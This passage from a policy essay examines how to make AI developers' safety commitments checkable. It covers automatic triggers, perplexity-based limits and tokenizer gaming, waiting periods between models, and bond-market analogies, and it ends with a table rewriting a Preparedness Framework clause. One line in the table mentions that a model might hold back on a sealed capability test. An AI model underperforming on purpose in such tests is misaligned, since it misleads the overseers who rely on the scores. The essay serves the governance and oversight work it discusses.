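In most frameworks, nothing happens until the company's leaders decide that a model has crossed a threshold. Finally, then, a promise could make the response start automatically when a score reaches the cut-off, unless named executives publish a signed decision to stop it. Outsiders would know in advance who could cancel the response, and would know afterwards to expect either the response or a signed decision cancelling it.

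A company could evade this kind of commitment by delaying the test. To prevent that, the commitment can set a date for each test and treat a missing result as if the threshold had been crossed. Executives might also sign waivers routinely, though each one would be public. False alarms would sometimes trigger the response, and the company would lose days of training before it discovered the error.

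### Pachocki's shared limits

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers agree not to go past a shared limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

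Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. The usual score is the log-perplexity, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next (formula from AI Engineer, an online guide). A lower score means better predictions.

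If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its log-perplexity, using natural logarithms, is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or about 0.77. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of about 2.15, roughly that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. A better model that gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.85 would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

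Small differences like this one matter a lot in Pachocki's account. He put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and wrote that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

A score of this kind exists once pretraining ends, before the company has turned the model into a product or tested it for dangerous abilities. If every developer published its scores, outsiders could watch each developer approach the limit. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft has already published a score for its MAI-2 Base model, 0.819 on OpenAI's test data. The two companies' scores are comparable because both use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

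Other companies use different tokenizers, and a developer near the limit could easily avoid crossing it by switching to one with longer tokens. Suppose a model's −log p values for a 1,000-byte text add up to 190. If the tokenizer splits the text into 280 tokens, the model scores 0.68 per token. Lower scores are better, so it has crossed a limit of 0.70. If the tokenizer splits the text into 250 longer tokens, an equally good model scores 0.76 and hasn't crossed the limit. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested reporting bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text and gives about 0.27 in both cases.

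A harder problem to fix is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was much more capable. A perplexity limit would have missed most of that progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that rules built around pretraining might stop working as companies found other ways to improve their models. Pretraining has since sped up again at OpenAI, which makes the measure more useful now. But a developer stopped at the limit could still put its effort into later training.

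For now, outsiders can't check OpenAI's scores, because the test data is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*) and only people OpenAI gives access to it can repeat the measurement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki's proposal set no first limit and no date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. The proposal would therefore make the trigger fairly visible but leave the condition for lifting the limit almost entirely to judgement.

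### Amodei's waiting period

Eight days later, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a rule to pace frontier AI development as a whole. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests, and the risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as releases, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei wants a law because a single company that abandons its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk.

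The speed limit, the most specific part, would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build a more capable one. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a shorter version of this limit.

This duty falls due with every new frontier model, so each company would soon have a track record that outsiders could examine. An embedded evaluator could use the company's logs to confirm when each wait began and ended.

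The terms would leave as much to judgement as those of the 14-day wait. A company might, for example, keep a model officially "in training" while its researchers used an unfinished copy. The agency would also have to judge when to extend the wait, though it could at least publish its reasons each time.

The benefit of a waiting period may be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add "an extra year or two". The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. This explanation is plausible whatever the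 exact figures.

Gupta explains in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that the fifth part of Amodei's proposal would stop companies from training or deploying more capable models unless they met matching safety standards. This would write an if-then commitment into law. Outsiders' ability to check it would depend on the limits and standards legislators chose.

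### Would developers game a fixed trigger?

Once a number has consequences, people who can influence it have a reason to do so. Borrowers in the bond market have had such a reason for several years.

A company that sells a sustainability-linked bond promises to pay more interest if it fails to meet a stated target by a stated date. The Italian energy company Enel sold bonds whose rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point if its direct emissions in 2023 exceeded 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. Emissions were 160 grams, and the rate went up. The increase costs Enel €2.5 million a year for each €1 billion borrowed. The contract set the measure, the date and the payment beforehand, so investors could follow Enel's emissions year by year and nobody at Enel had to decide whether to pay.

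Studies of the wider market are less encouraging. The economists Julian Kölbel and Adrien-Paul Lambillon found that investors accepted lower interest on these bonds than on ordinary bonds from the same companies. In the early market, the average saving was larger than the maximum penalty a company could face. Imtiaz Ul Haq and Djeneba Doumbia described in a World Bank working paper how issuers can shrink the penalty by setting a late target date or keeping a right to repay the bond early.

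Suppose a company borrows €1 billion for ten years, and its green promise lowers the interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point, saving it €10 million. If it misses the target and the quarter-point penalty applies only for the last three years, it pays €7.5 million in penalties and still gains €2.5 million from the promise.

A trigger based on an accurate, regulated number can still fail to go off before a collapse, as happened with Credit Suisse's contingent convertible bonds. A bank that sells such bonds writes off the debt, or turns it into shares, if its capital falls below a fixed percentage of its risk-weighted assets, often 7 percent. The bank calculates the ratio itself under regulatory rules. Credit Suisse reported 14.1 percent at the end of 2022, twice that level, and collapsed less than three months later. The Swiss regulator then ordered it to write off about 16 billion francs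 of these bonds under terms separate from the capital trigger. A Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that the order was unlawful. One bank is weak evidence of how often such triggers fail.

AI developers could probably game their commitments more easily than companies that issue bonds tied to emissions targets. Emissions have an agreed unit and outside firms verify them, but there is no agreed unit for an AI model's ability to help with a weapon. Bondholders also have a contract and can sue. A quarter-point of interest compensates an investor for a missed target, but no payment would make up for a catastrophe, so an AI commitment has to prevent the act as well as penalize it. The comparison still supports setting a penalty larger than the gain from making the promise and using more than one measure.

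### Wrong thresholds and dangerous tests

A threshold set early may be in the wrong place. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity. LawAI, a legal research organisation, gives the standard reply that laws need thresholds anyway, and that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is no less arbitrary than one of 66. This argument is weaker for AI, because a limit slightly too high could let through a model with a new and dangerous ability, whereas a driver at 66 is about as dangerous as one at 65. That is a reason to set limits low, accept some unnecessary halts, and review the limits on fixed dates, with the notice period applying to any loosening.

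Publishing tests could also spread dangerous knowledge, since a good set of questions on making a pathogen is partly a guide to making one. A model trained on the questions will also score well without having the ability. Developers can avoid most of these problems by publishing the cut-off, the scoring rules and a hash of the questions, and leaving the questions with an outside body. Publishing scores would still carry some risk, because thieves could use a quarterly table of each model's distance from the cut-off to decide which company's model to steal.

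### One promise, rewritten

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a typical vague commitment. The table breaks down each clause of that commitment as it applies to cybersecurity. The numbers are only examples.

| Original clause | Checkable version | What outsiders still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| "Covered systems" | Every model that beats the company's previous best on a named public test, whether or not the company plans to release it | Whether the company has declared every model |
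| "that reach High capability" | A score of 50 percent or more on a sealed test whose hash is already public. A named outside body runs it within 14 days of the end of training and counts cheating as success. A missing result counts as a crossing | Whether the test matches the real danger, and whether the model holds back |
| "must have safeguards" | Misuse filters on every platform in a register, and security for the weights that an auditor has already tested on the current model | Whether the register is complete |
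| "that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" | Hired attackers, given 1,000 hours, get useful help on no more than 1 of 100 set tasks | Whether real attackers are better, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| "before they are deployed" | Before anyone uses the model except the teams that test and secure it | Quiet use by other staff |
| No equivalent | If any condition fails, use of the model stops within 24 hours unless the board publishes a signed waiver. Weaker terms need 90 days' notice and never apply to a model already in training | Whether the board would sign a waiver to protect an important release |

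An outsider could start checking this version on the day the company published it. The hash, the outside body's contract, the register of platforms and the auditor's report on the current model would exist before any model scored 50 percent. If the company hadn't appointed the outside body after six months, anyone could see that it had broken its promise, even if no model had reached that score.
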